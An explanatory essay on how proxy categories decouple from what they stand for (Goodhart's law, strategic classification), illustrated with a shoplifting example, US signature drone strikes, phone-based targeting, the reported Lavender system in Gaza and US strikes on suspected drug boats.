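# Proxy categories that hold at launch and collapse once people adapt

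## What a proxy category is and how it stops working

A proxy category is a visible feature that an organisation uses to sort people, payments, messages or machines when it cannot see the thing it cares about. Banks look at the age of an account because they cannot see fraud, and armies look for a carried weapon because they cannot see allegiance. Organisations usually choose a feature because it went together with the hidden thing in past cases. That link can weaken once a rule depends on it, because some people change what they show and others come to show the feature for their own reasons. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Machine learning researchers study much the same problem under the names strategic classification and performative prediction.

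### A rucksack at the shop door

Suppose a supermarket wants to catch shoplifters at its exit (the figures here are invented). In one week 10,000 people visit, and 500 leave with goods they have not paid for. Those 500 are the *target category*, the group the shop wants its rule to pick out. The guard at the door cannot see who has stolen something, so the manager tells him to stop anyone with a large rucksack. The rucksack is the *proxy*, an observable feature the shop uses in place of the target category. A *flag* is the guard's decision that a customer has a large rucksack. A customer's *label* is what the shop later learns about them more reliably, from a search or camera footage.

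Suppose 400 of the 500 shoplifters carry a large rucksack, and so do 190 of the 9,500 customers who pay. The guard flags all 590. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that belong to the target category, here 400 / 590, or 68%. *Recall* is the share of the target category that the flags catch, here 400 / 500, or 80%. Since one customer in twenty steals, a guard who stopped people at random would be right 5% of the time, so the rucksack is a very good proxy.

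Once word gets around, 200 shoplifters leave their rucksacks at home and keep stealing. In the same month, the shop starts charging for carrier bags, and the number of paying customers with rucksacks doubles to 380. Precision is now 200 / 580, or 34%, and recall is 200 / 500, or 40%. The guard stops 580 people a week, down only slightly from 590, so a manager who watches only the number of stops will think the rule works as it did at launch. But 300 thieves a week now get past the guard, up from 100, and twice as many honest customers have to open their bags.

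This loss of the statistical link between proxy and target category after deployment is called *decoupling*, and it is a matter of degree. Even at 34%, the guard does almost seven times better than chance. Whether that justifies 380 needless searches depends on how burdensome a search is.

The number of flags stayed the same only because two changes cancelled out. The changes look quite different when taken separately. The table also includes a better possible outcome, in which 200 of the thieves with rucksacks stop carrying them and stop stealing.

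| What happened | Thieves | Thieves with rucksack | Others with rucksack | Flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 500 | 400 | 190 | 590 | 68% | 80% |
| Both changes | 500 | 200 | 380 | 580 | 34% | 40% |
| Only the thieves adapt | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 | 51% | 40% |
| Only other customers change | 500 | 400 | 380 | 780 | 51% | 80% |
| 200 thieves stop stealing | 300 | 200 | 190 | 390 | 51% | 67% |

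Precision falls to 51% in each of the last three rows, but for different reasons. The guard cannot distinguish the row in which thieves hide from the row in which they reform, because in both he makes 390 stops and 200 are correct. The two rows differ only in the people he let pass. An operator who has labels only for flagged cases therefore cannot tell whether thieves have learned to dodge the rule or the rule has cut theft by 40%. To find out, the operator needs something like a *random audit*, which checks people chosen at random, whether or not the rule flags them.

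### Routes to decoupling

Shoplifters who leave the rucksack at home are an example of *evasion*, in which members of the target category stop showing the proxy. How many do so depends a good deal on the *manipulation cost*, the effort or expense of changing a feature without changing what it stands for. For a rucksack, it is close to zero.

*Imitation* needs a favourable proxy, one that people want to show. If the guard waves through anyone with a loyalty card, thieves will apply for loyalty cards. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes the same thing in hiring. An imagined company screens applicants for a software job partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Past applicants with a busy record tended to be good programmers. But tools can produce such a record automatically, and once enough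 applicants use them, a busy record is weak evidence of skill.

A proxy can fail without anyone being deceptive. The paying customers who started using rucksacks wanted to carry their shopping. This is *spillover*, in which people outside the target category come to show the proxy because the rule or their circumstances changed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, using the example of a navigation system. When a concert ends, the system predicts that a small side road will be the fastest way out, a crowd of drivers take it, and the road clogs. The prediction was sound until people acted on it. The paper uses D(θ) for the data that an operator meets after deploying a model with settings θ, which makes explicit that the data depend on the model in use.

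Sometimes the operator changes what the proxy means. Suppose the manager starts to judge the guard by the number of people he stops, and the guard begins to treat ordinary shoulder bags as large rucksacks. A flag then no longer means what it did, even though the customers behave as before. The psychologist Donald Campbell gives an example from American crime statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He says the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, because police forces left some crimes unrecorded and moved others into less serious classes.

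*Background drift* is decoupling that would have happened without any reaction to the rule. The charge for carrier bags would have led more shoppers to carry rucksacks even if the guard had ignored them, so the doubling from 190 to 380 is background drift as well as spillover. A change can be both because spillover is defined by who has come to show the proxy, and background drift by whether the change would have happened anyway. To find out how much of a decline is due to the rule, the shop would need a comparison, such as a branch that introduced the same charge but gave its guard no instructions about rucksacks.

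All of these require a link that existed and then weakened. Some proxies were poor from the start, which is a different failure. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, makes the same distinction. A statistical regularity may be entirely spurious, which matters, but Goodhart's law concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place during data collection.

In practice the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the shop based its figure of 80% recall on past arrests, and its guards had always searched rucksacks more than anything else. The records would leave out most thieves without rucksacks, and true recall might have been 40% all along. When a better count found the missing thieves, the drop in measured recall would look exactly like evasion, and the manager would blame shoplifters for a mistake in the original statistics. A claim that a proxy collapsed therefore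 needs a measurement from before people could react, taken on cases that nobody selected using the proxy.

### Gaming and improvement

A rule can still work after people change a feature in response to it. Researchers distinguish *gaming*, in which only the feature changes, from *improvement*, in which the quality it is meant to indicate changes too. In a hiring example from König and colleagues, a rejected applicant could earn a master's degree in software engineering or inflate a GitHub record. Applicants learn something by earning the degree, so a later version of the screening model will probably still reward it. Inflating a record adds no skill, and when the company refits its model on the new applicants, the feature may lose its weight altogether. Applicants who followed the advice to build up a record are then rejected again, as, presumably, are self-taught programmers whose honest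 record was the best evidence they had.

Whether a change counts as gaming depends on the target category as much as on the feature. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) considers a bank predicting who will repay a loan. Income may affect repayment, but education in this example correlates with repayment only because both reflect a person's social and economic background. More schooling would then change the bank's prediction without making the borrower more likely to repay, even though the same schooling made the job applicant a better engineer. When people work to improve a spurious feature like this, they add false positives, while improving a causal feature can turn a bad credit risk into a good one.

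Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have adapted. The bank requires an income so high that anyone who meets it will repay, whatever their hidden circumstances, and everyone who would otherwise be refused raises their income to meet it. This result holds only if hidden circumstances matter within a limited range and applicants want the loan enough to raise their incomes that far and are able to do so, which many would-be borrowers are not.

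A decision rule can also change the outcome it predicts, even when the people it classifies neither game it nor improve. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The rucksack is a clear example of a proxy that people can game, because carrying one or leaving it at home does not change whether someone is a thief. If the guard's presence persuades some people to stop stealing, the improvement comes from their fear of being caught, not from a change in what they carry.

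### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

Most later writing on the subject draws on three texts from the mid-1970s. The texts make different claims based on different kinds of evidence, though writers often treat them as one idea.

Goodhart's law began as a joke about central banks. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by steering a measure of the money stock, and each tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have weakened some of them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any regularity statisticians have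 observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The printed source is Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), which deals with Britain's troubled experience of a new system of monetary control after 1971. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the law in a catchier form in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

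The comparison between chosen and unchosen measures is useful evidence because the oil shock hit both. It is not conclusive, because a measure that a central bank picks for its steady record was probably steady partly by luck, and would have looked worse afterwards even if nobody had targeted it. Goodhart himself claims only "some limited empirical observation" for the law. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) treat it more formally in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, which studies predictive models that a statistician fits to clean historical data and then applies to people who can alter their features with some effort or expense.

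Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, offered a derivation. The equations in a model of the economy describe how people decide, people decide in the light of what they expect, and a change of policy changes what it is reasonable to expect. A change of policy will therefore alter the equations that economists were using to forecast its effects. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified form of his model,

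output = trend + b × (inflation − π),

where π is the inflation that people have come to expect and b is a positive number. Sellers see the price of their own good rise and cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more. As long as π stays put, the data trace a steady line on which more inflation goes with more output. A government that takes the line for a menu and raises inflation permanently raises π too. The bracket returns to zero on average, and output to its trend.

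In this example, no one cheats, and people don't need to know that the government is watching the curve. Lucas is less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. He accepts that the existing models forecast well over short periods, and he thinks economists have some hope of predicting how people will respond to a policy if it is an announced and well-understood rule. He adds in a footnote that the equations also drift for other reasons, such as technological change.

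Campbell, who had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in 1974, was writing about the evaluation of social programmes. He proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will face to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Neither Goodhart's remark nor Lucas's argument includes the second claim.

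The 2011 reprint of Campbell's paper describes police departments judged by the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. One researcher believed that burglars had not committed many of the crimes they confessed to. These confessions raised the share of crimes counted as solved but made justice worse. In Texarkana, a school district paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on it. Campbell thought such tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, so this is a case of decoupling rather than a bad test.

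Campbell's evidence is, as he says, "predominantly anecdotal". His closest approach to a controlled comparison is between Chicago's vote count and its census. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. In his examples, the people who distort the numbers are mostly officials, teachers and soldiers who are judged by them. In the shop example, Lucas's reasoning fits the thieves who leave their rucksacks at home, while Campbell's fits the guard who has a quota of stops.

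## Weapons, gatherings and phones as signs of a militant

Armies and intelligence agencies have used proxies to decide whom to kill. In a *signature strike*, the attacker does not know who the targeted people are, and fires because their behaviour fits a pattern that analysts link with militants. The pattern is the proxy, and militants are the target category. The United States has carried out such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, mostly with drones.

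In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko dates signature strikes to early 2008, when the Bush administration stopped requiring operators in Pakistan to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before firing. That summer it loosened the test again, to what one official called "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard". Barack Obama reportedly objected when the CIA's deputy director explained the practice to him, but he let it continue in Pakistan and authorised it in Yemen in April 2012.

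### The patterns officials described

The Obama administration did not discuss signature strikes in public, so outsiders had to piece the criteria together from scattered remarks, many of them anonymous. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected these remarks. The table gives the date each description became public, except for the cable, which is listed by its own date.

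| Date | Country | Pattern | Who described it, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2008 | Pakistan | Convoys that look like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run | American and Pakistani officials, New York Times |
| Oct 2009 | Pakistan | Terrorist training camps | US diplomatic cable, WikiLeaks |
| Jan 2010 | Pakistan | Gatherings of militant groups, or training complexes | Current and former officials, Los Angeles Times |
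| May 2010 | Pakistan | Bomb-making, or training to fight in Afghanistan | Officials, Los Angeles Times |
| Feb 2011 | Pakistan | Travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, or possession of explosives | US officials, Washington Post |
| Sept 2011 | Pakistan | Running a training camp, or consorting with known militants | Senior American official, New Yorker |
| Mar 2012 | Pakistan | Large groups of armed men | Senior intelligence official, Associated Press |
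| Apr 2012 | Pakistan | Armed militants travelling by truck towards the war in Afghanistan | Administration officials, Washington Post |
| Nov 2012 | Pakistan | "A male between the ages of 20 and 40" | Cameron Munter, former ambassador to Pakistan, Daily Beast |
| Jan 2013 | Pakistan | Armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border, or training | Dennis Blair, former Director of National Intelligence, Council on Foreign Relations |
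| Apr 2012 | Yemen | Clear indication of an al-Qaeda leader, or of a plot against Americans or targets in the United States | Administration officials, Washington Post |
| Jan 2013 | Yemen | People personally involved in trying to kill Americans, or a sign such as a truck fitted out to attack the embassy in Sanaa | Senior administration official, Washington Post |

These patterns vary widely in how much they prove. Assembling a car bomb is itself dangerous, so a bomb-maker cannot drop the sign without dropping the activity. A group of armed men may be a militia, a wedding party or the police. Several of the descriptions are circular, because an observer who can recognise "armed militants" in a truck, or "known militants" in a meeting, has already made the identification that the pattern was supposed to supply. Munter's definition is so loose that it covers most young men in the country. In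 May 2012 a senior official repeated a joke that the CIA takes "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp.

The Yemen criteria are stricter because they require a link to a plot against Americans or to an al-Qaeda leader. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that strikes there were not supposed to hit foot soldiers fighting only the Yemeni government. ProPublica reports that some strikes appear to have hit such fighters anyway, according to experts.

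### Whether a weapon ever marked a militant

Carrying a weapon distinguishes a militant only where most other men are unarmed. In Pakistan's tribal areas and in Afghanistan, other men were often armed too. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, describe an enemy without uniforms or standard equipment living within an "armed culture", which leaves an observer in the air with little to identify a militant by.

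Suppose a district has 10,000 men, of whom 300 are militants. Nine in ten militants carry a rifle, and so do four in ten of the other men. A rule that flagged every man with a rifle would catch 270 militants and 3,880 others. Its recall would be 90%, but its precision would be only 6.5%, about twice the 3% expected from choosing men at random. If only one in a hundred of the other men carried a rifle, the rule's precision would be 74%, even though the militants behaved exactly the same.

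Most of the patterns in the table combine a weapon with something else, such as a truck heading for the border, and a combination can identify militants much better than a rifle alone. But observers also misjudge each part. Lewis and Vavrichek report that American forces in Afghanistan killed people who seemed to be planting bombs but were digging drainage ditches, and others whose "weapons" were farm tools. They also describe a case of guilt by association in Uruzgan province in 2010. A Predator drone crew decided that two civilian vehicles carried Taliban fighters, and when a third vehicle joined them, the crew assumed it was an enemy vehicle too. A helicopter then attacked all three, causing dozens of civilian casualties.

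An attacker may never learn that it mistook civilians for militants. In July 2008, in Deh Bala in eastern Afghanistan, American aircraft struck a group of people walking to a wedding. A military spokesman denied that anyone except combatants had been harmed. Local people found and identified the bodies, and an American inquiry later confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. In Pakistan, the United States had far fewer people on the ground who could discover such a mistake, and it judged the results of its strikes largely from the air.

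The way officials counted the dead made this worse. Zenko quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence obtained after their deaths proved them innocent. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, since people in an area of known terrorist activity were "probably up to no good". But it means that men killed because the proxy flagged them are labelled combatants mostly because they were flagged. An agency that counts this way will record high precision even if the proxy is worthless, and will keep recording it if the proxy deteriorates.

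No one has published a measurement of how well weapons or gatherings distinguished militants from other men before the strikes began. A weapon alone was probably a poor proxy from the start, rather than a good one that later collapsed.

### How militants and civilians changed their behaviour

Militants discussed how to avoid drones. *Al-Qaida tipsheet on avoiding drones found in Mali* (Callimachi, 2013) describes a document that the Associated Press found in Timbuktu after Islamist fighters had fled. A commander of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen wrote it, and an extremist website first published it on 2 June 2011. Extremist forums republished it at least three times, including after strikes that killed well-known figures in Yemen and Pakistan. Some of its 22 tips involve decoys. Lawfare regarded others as little more than common sense, including staying out of sight, using electronic communications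 less and not meeting other fighters in the open.

The document is good evidence that al-Qaeda knew which signs drone operators watched for, but weaker evidence of what fighters did. Residents of two Malian towns told the Associated Press they had seen fighters hiding their vehicles, but those fighters were facing French warplanes, and the drones over Mali at the time were unarmed. No one in that report saw fighters do the same in Pakistan or Yemen.

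For *Precise and Popular*, Ansari (2022) interviewed 116 residents of Pakistan's tribal areas. She writes that the leaders of the Pakistani Taliban went into hiding, could no longer all meet in one place, and lost some control over their men. In *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025) cite similar research by the political scientist Asfandyar Mir, which found that fear of strikes in Pakistan led militants to move and communicate less.

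Militants can evade the rule by no longer gathering, but this weakens the group. A shoplifter loses almost nothing by leaving a rucksack at home, whereas an armed group that cannot gather has trouble training, giving orders or settling who succeeds a dead commander. Ansari describes infighting and desertions, and says the group eventually lost its hold on the area. An attacker might therefore be content for militants to stop gathering, even though the rule then catches fewer of them. Hiding a rifle is much less disruptive.

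Civilians changed their habits too. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) quotes a resident of the border region from an earlier study: "we try to avoid going to each other's homes." He also avoided newcomers, because he could not tell who might be a target. This is the opposite of spillover, because people outside the target category stop showing the proxy. It could even make the proxy more accurate. Suppose there are 100 gatherings a month, 40 of them of militants. If militants give up three quarters of theirs and civilians a quarter, 10 of the remaining 55 are militant, or 18%. If civilians give up three quarters and militants a quarter, the figure is 30 out of 45, or 67%. The interviews do not show which group gave up more. In the second case the attacker's accuracy improves because ordinary people visit each other less, and casualty counts do not record that harm.

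### The case for the strikes, and "near certainty"

Defenders of signature strikes say that nobody fired based on a single sighting. According to ProPublica, officials said the intelligence was thorough and drew on "days" of drone surveillance as well as other sources. One official told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that the targets' actions over time had made the threat obvious. Long observation does help prevent some errors, since a man who digs in a field every morning is probably a farmer. It is less useful where militants and other armed men live in outwardly similar ways. Lewis and Vavrichek also doubt that drones in themselves protect civilians. In data from Afghanistan, drone strikes were more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by manned aircraft.

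Ansari's interviews are the strongest evidence from people who lived under the strikes. Two thirds of the 116 residents she interviewed favoured the drone programme. These supporters acknowledged that it had killed civilians but said most strikes killed only militants. One man from North Waziristan had seen drones overhead for weeks at a time and said his village had escaped attack because it had no militants. Ansari had expected to find that drones killed more civilians than militants. She looked for people from all seven tribal agencies and from different backgrounds, but she did not choose them at random. The Taliban had also ruled the area by violence, so residents had good reason to welcome its enemies. Still, their view differs sharply from national opinion. In a 2012 poll that Raman and colleagues cite, 94% of Pakistanis thought the strikes killed too many civilians.

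Her respondents also cited a terrible failure in 2011, when a drone fired two missiles at a *jirga*, an assembly of tribesmen, in Datta Khel in North Waziristan. The strike killed more than 40 people, including members of a lightly armed local police force. From the air, a peaceful assembly with armed police in it looks much like several of the patterns officials described. The attack set off a dispute within the Obama administration and a review of its procedures.

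In a speech in May 2013, Obama announced a stricter rule for strikes outside declared war zones. Raman and colleagues list its four requirements: the target posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, capture was infeasible, it was nearly certain that the target was the right one, and it was nearly certain that no civilians would die. The earlier standard had been "reasonable" certainty. The new rule was partly a change of proxy, because it moved the burden of proof away from behaviour that looked like terrorism and towards positive identification of a particular target.

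Raman and colleagues tried to measure the effect with data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which compiles press reports and official statements on each strike. They used a regression discontinuity, which fits one trend to the months before a change and another to the months after, then measures the jump where the two meet. They placed the change in July 2011, almost two years before the speech, because officials told them the new standard was already coming into use and because a statistical search of the casualty data showed a break at that point. They estimate that the new standard led to about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month. The average share of the dead reported as combatants rose from 69% before July 2011 to 95% afterwards.

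The improvement is large, but its cause is less clear. Choosing a date partly because the data break there makes it easier to find a jump. In the most demanding version of the test, the monthly estimate is borderline significant with a 22-month window and not significant with a 48-month one. The researchers found no jump in civilian deaths per strike when they analysed strikes individually. They also concede that militants may have changed their behaviour in ways that made mistakes less common, and that the most dangerous leaders were dead by then.

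The decline also began earlier. In the minimum figures that Lewis and Vavrichek take from the same Bureau, 64% of strikes before 2008 killed at least one civilian, compared with 34% in 2008 and 2009 and about 13% from 2010. The highest rate comes from the years before signature strikes officially began, when there were very few strikes. Ansari attributes the decline to better drones, more analysts and linguists, and better intelligence during Obama's first term. This explanation fits the timing, and the new standard may have added to an improvement already under way.

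None of these figures measures the precision of the pattern itself. A strike can hit the right man and also kill his family, whose deaths count as civilian casualties although the identification was correct. It can also kill armed villagers whom the press reports as militants, and this counts as a success. Lewis and Vavrichek warn that reporters had little access to the tribal areas and sometimes relied on intelligence sources that did not know about the civilian deaths. Even the most favourable count is not fully certain. Ansari says that no local civilian death was reported from 2013 onwards, while the data in *Double Standards* include seven civilian deaths after May 2013. Her figure covers only local people, which may explain some of the gap.

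The casualty data do not show a collapse. Militants were circulating advice on avoiding drones by 2011, yet the recorded share of civilians among the dead fell. But the attackers were changing their rules and equipment over the same years, so the data cannot show how well the original patterns would have worked if the attackers had kept using them.

### From a person to a SIM card to a strike

Drone operators often located a particular person by his phone. In 2014 The Intercept published an account from an anonymous former drone operator who had worked with the Joint Special Operations Command, the military command that ran many of the strikes, and with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

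He said analysts first linked a person to a SIM card, the removable chip that identifies a phone to its network. They used the person's voice and pattern of contacts, including friends, commander and subordinates. A device on an aircraft then imitated a phone mast so that the phone would connect to it, and located the card to within about 30 feet. Cameras watched the place, and a drone fired or soldiers raided it. "We're not going after people," he said, "we're going after their phones". In his experience, signals intelligence triggered almost 90% of the operations against important targets in Afghanistan.

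The proxy holds only if each step holds. Suppose the SIM card belongs to the right man in 90% of cases, he is carrying it in 90% of those, and the location is correct in 90% of those. The strike then hits him about 73% of the time. If people start to swap cards and the chance that he is carrying his own falls to 50%, the hit rate drops to about 40%. The aircraft still locates the card as accurately as before, so an agency that judges its system by how well it finds phones won't notice the drop.

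According to the operator, some senior Taliban leaders knew about the tracking and exchanged SIM cards at random with the men in their units. The operator said that some targets had as many as 16 cards linked to their names, and that others did not know about the tracking and lent their phones to friends, wives or children. The exchange among fighters is evasion by the leader, and a strike on his old card will probably kill another fighter. That fighter belongs to the target category if it means militants in general, but not if it means the man whose death the president had authorised. Lending a phone within a family is spillover, and it can leave a child carrying a phone that marks its user as a militant. Of the signs in this section, the phone is probably the easiest to separate from its owner, because swapping or lending a card takes much less effort than giving up meetings.

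The account of the exchanges comes largely from this one man. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator who spoke under his own name, partly supported it. He said that targets had become more careful with phones and changed cards or handsets, but also that crews like his had little idea where their intelligence came from. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA confirm that the agency located phones for strikes, but they are not reported to confirm that Taliban leaders mixed up their cards. Neither the operator nor the documents provide a count of strikes that hit the wrong person for this reason.

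A spokeswoman for the National Security Council replied that the government's assessments were "not based on a single piece of information", but would not say whether strikes ever went ahead without human sources. The operator agreed that a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but said both often involved NSA data. If so, the second source may add little, because both could lead to the wrong man through the same SIM card. The operator also insisted that the method had killed real terrorists and broken up networks that planted roadside bombs.

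### What phone records revealed about civilians in Yemen

Phone records also provide the best measurement of how strikes affected people nearby. Bertolotti and colleagues obtained more than 12 billion records of calls and texts from a large Yemeni phone company, covering about six million subscribers between January 2010 and October 2012. Each record shows the time of the call or text and the masts that handled it, but not its content. The researchers matched the records with 74 American drone strikes and left out another 34 in rural areas without coverage. They treated a subscriber who made a call within 15 miles of a strike around the time it happened as exposed.

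On the day of a strike, exposed people travelled an average of 24% further than before. About 5% of them, or roughly 4,500 subscribers, left the area for at least 24 hours, and about a quarter of those were still away after a month. The researchers compared this with five other violent events in Yemen that had unusually high casualties, including bombings and a gun attack on a police academy. After these, an average of 1.7% of exposed subscribers left, and none stayed away for more than 30 days. Five events make a small comparison group, but they were deadlier than the average drone strike, so they might have been expected to drive away more people.

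Calls surged as well, with the number made within 15 miles of a strike doubling in the first hour, according to *Hidden Costs of Precision*, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's summary of the research. An earlier study of Yemeni records, *The effect of drone strikes on civilian communication* (Christia, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2021), had found sharp but local rises in communication after strikes.

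The study did not measure whether the 74 strikes hit their intended targets or whether militants had become harder to recognise. The researchers believe that nearly all those who fled were civilians, partly because 97% of them went to territory under government control, while al-Qaeda's fighters tended to retreat to their own strongholds. This inference also relies on a visible feature, where people fled, but it is reasonable.

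The results quantify the spillover from strikes onto ordinary people, thousands of whom suddenly moved house, travelled further and made more calls after a strike. Bertolotti and colleagues note that American planners did not use such mass movements to choose targets, so in Yemen the change probably did not affect later strikes. Such changes would matter much more in a system that scored individuals by how often they moved or changed their phones.

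### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army has reportedly used such a system in Gaza, an artificial intelligence system called Lavender, to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Abraham (2024) reported this on 3 April 2024 in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call that relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to GZERO Media, the number of potential targets was 37,000.

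Human Rights Watch gives the fullest account of how the system probably works. Engineers start with records of people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and a much larger set of records about everyone else. An algorithm computes which characteristics are common among the suspects and scores every other resident by how closely they resemble that group. Officers choose the score above which the army may treat someone as a target. The proxy is therefore a resemblance across many features, none of which decides the result alone.

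The full list of features is not public. The examples cited come from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. Common Dreams quotes Abraham's report on three of them: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing mobile phones every few months, and changing address often. In peacetime these could help identify militants, since someone who fears surveillance has reason to change phones and addresses.

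Civilians in a war also have reasons to change phones. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli army told more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes within 24 hours. Israel had cut the power lines, and the fighting badly damaged the phone network. Human Rights Watch notes that people may change numbers or devices in such an emergency, and concludes that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person.

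Suppose, to use invented figures, that before the war 30% of militants and 3% of other residents had moved house within the past year. A recent move was ten times as common among militants, so a sensible scoring system would treat it as a strong sign. If 90% of both groups have moved since the war began, a recent move no longer helps to identify militants. A system that has kept its old settings will still raise the score of nearly everyone who fled, and more civilians will cross a fixed threshold. The feature would have decoupled from militancy without any deception, and the army's own evacuation order would have caused much of the change. Outsiders do not know how heavily the system weighted such features or whether engineers adjusted it, so they cannot tell whether this happened.

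Lavender's only reported accuracy figure is 90%. Citing Abraham's sources, Ynetnews reports that an intelligence unit found this rate in a random sample of the system's predictions, after which the army approved it for wide use. If the unit sampled people whom Lavender had marked, it measured precision but not how many militants the system had missed. Applied to all 37,000 people, a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. The figure does not show whether accuracy held after launch as more and more of the population moved, and no later check is public.

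The answer also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source told Abraham that some of Lavender's training data came from staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The source did not regard these staff as militants, according to the passage GZERO Media quotes. If the people judging the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted a civil servant as a correct identification. That would be a fault in the target category, and it would have existed before anyone in Gaza changed phones or fled.

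The army rejects this account. In its reply, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science and artificial intelligence described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research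 institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems.

A weak proxy does much less damage if someone checks each flag properly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's output could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people. But one of Abraham's sources, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, said that early in the war he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. An analyst can catch a woman marked by mistake that way, but cannot distinguish a militant from a man who has lost his home and changed his phone.

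## Speedboats as a sign of drug trafficking

Since September 2025 the United States has fired on small boats at sea that it believes are smuggling drugs, a method much like its earlier signature strikes. The first strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people in the Caribbean. The Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA, 2025), a research and advocacy group that opposes the strikes, had counted 249 dead in 70 attacks on 74 boats by 30 November 2026, including 23 people who survived an attack but were never recovered from the water. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports that another strike on 5 December killed two more, and gives a slightly lower total of 248 or more.

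The Pentagon named the campaign Operation Southern Spear. Air Force Times' *SOUTHCOM replaces Southern Spear with Western Hemisphere task force targeting criminal networks* reports that a new task force for the whole hemisphere replaced it in August 2026. The strikes resumed later that month after a two-month pause. For decades before the strikes, the Coast Guard stopped and searched suspect boats and arrested the crews, and it still does. *Killing Spree*, WOLA's report on the campaign (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reason for going further, which is that traffickers expect to lose 2% of their cargo and plan for it, so only blowing up their boats will stop them. By this reasoning, the strikes work mainly by changing what traffickers do.

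### What the attackers look for

The military describes its targets in nearly the same words each time. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, September 9, 2026* (2026) refers to a "go-fast vessel operating along established narco-trafficking routes" and adds that intelligence had confirmed the boat's part in trafficking. Smugglers favour such boats. In an average year before the strikes, American authorities detained 455 suspected traffickers, most of them on small open boats with three or four people aboard.

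But the fact that smugglers tend to use small boats doesn't show that people in small boats tend to be smugglers. Residents of the Colombian and Ecuadorian coasts told the New York Times that traffickers' speedboats often look the same as fishermen's. People who know the Caribbean coast of Colombia and Venezuela told El CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, that the same boats often carry drugs on the way out and passengers on the way back.

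The full criteria are classified, but they include more than the type of boat. General Francis Donovan, who heads Southern Command, testified in March 2026 that the choice depends on what the boat is doing and whether the people aboard belong to a "designated terrorist organization" (Lead Inspector General, *Operation Southern Spear*, 2026). According to Isacson and Walsh, the list has 24 groups. The military does not have to identify anyone aboard. Its order reportedly requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males are members or affiliates of a listed group, a lower standard than the "near certainty" required by Obama's later drone rules.

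"Affiliate" is a very loose term. After a briefing, Representative Sara Jacobs said that an affiliate could be "as much as three hops away" from a member. In a small fishing town, most residents are probably within three hops of the local crime boss. An official admitted that the military had counted only one of the 11 people killed in the first strike as a member and the other ten as affiliates.

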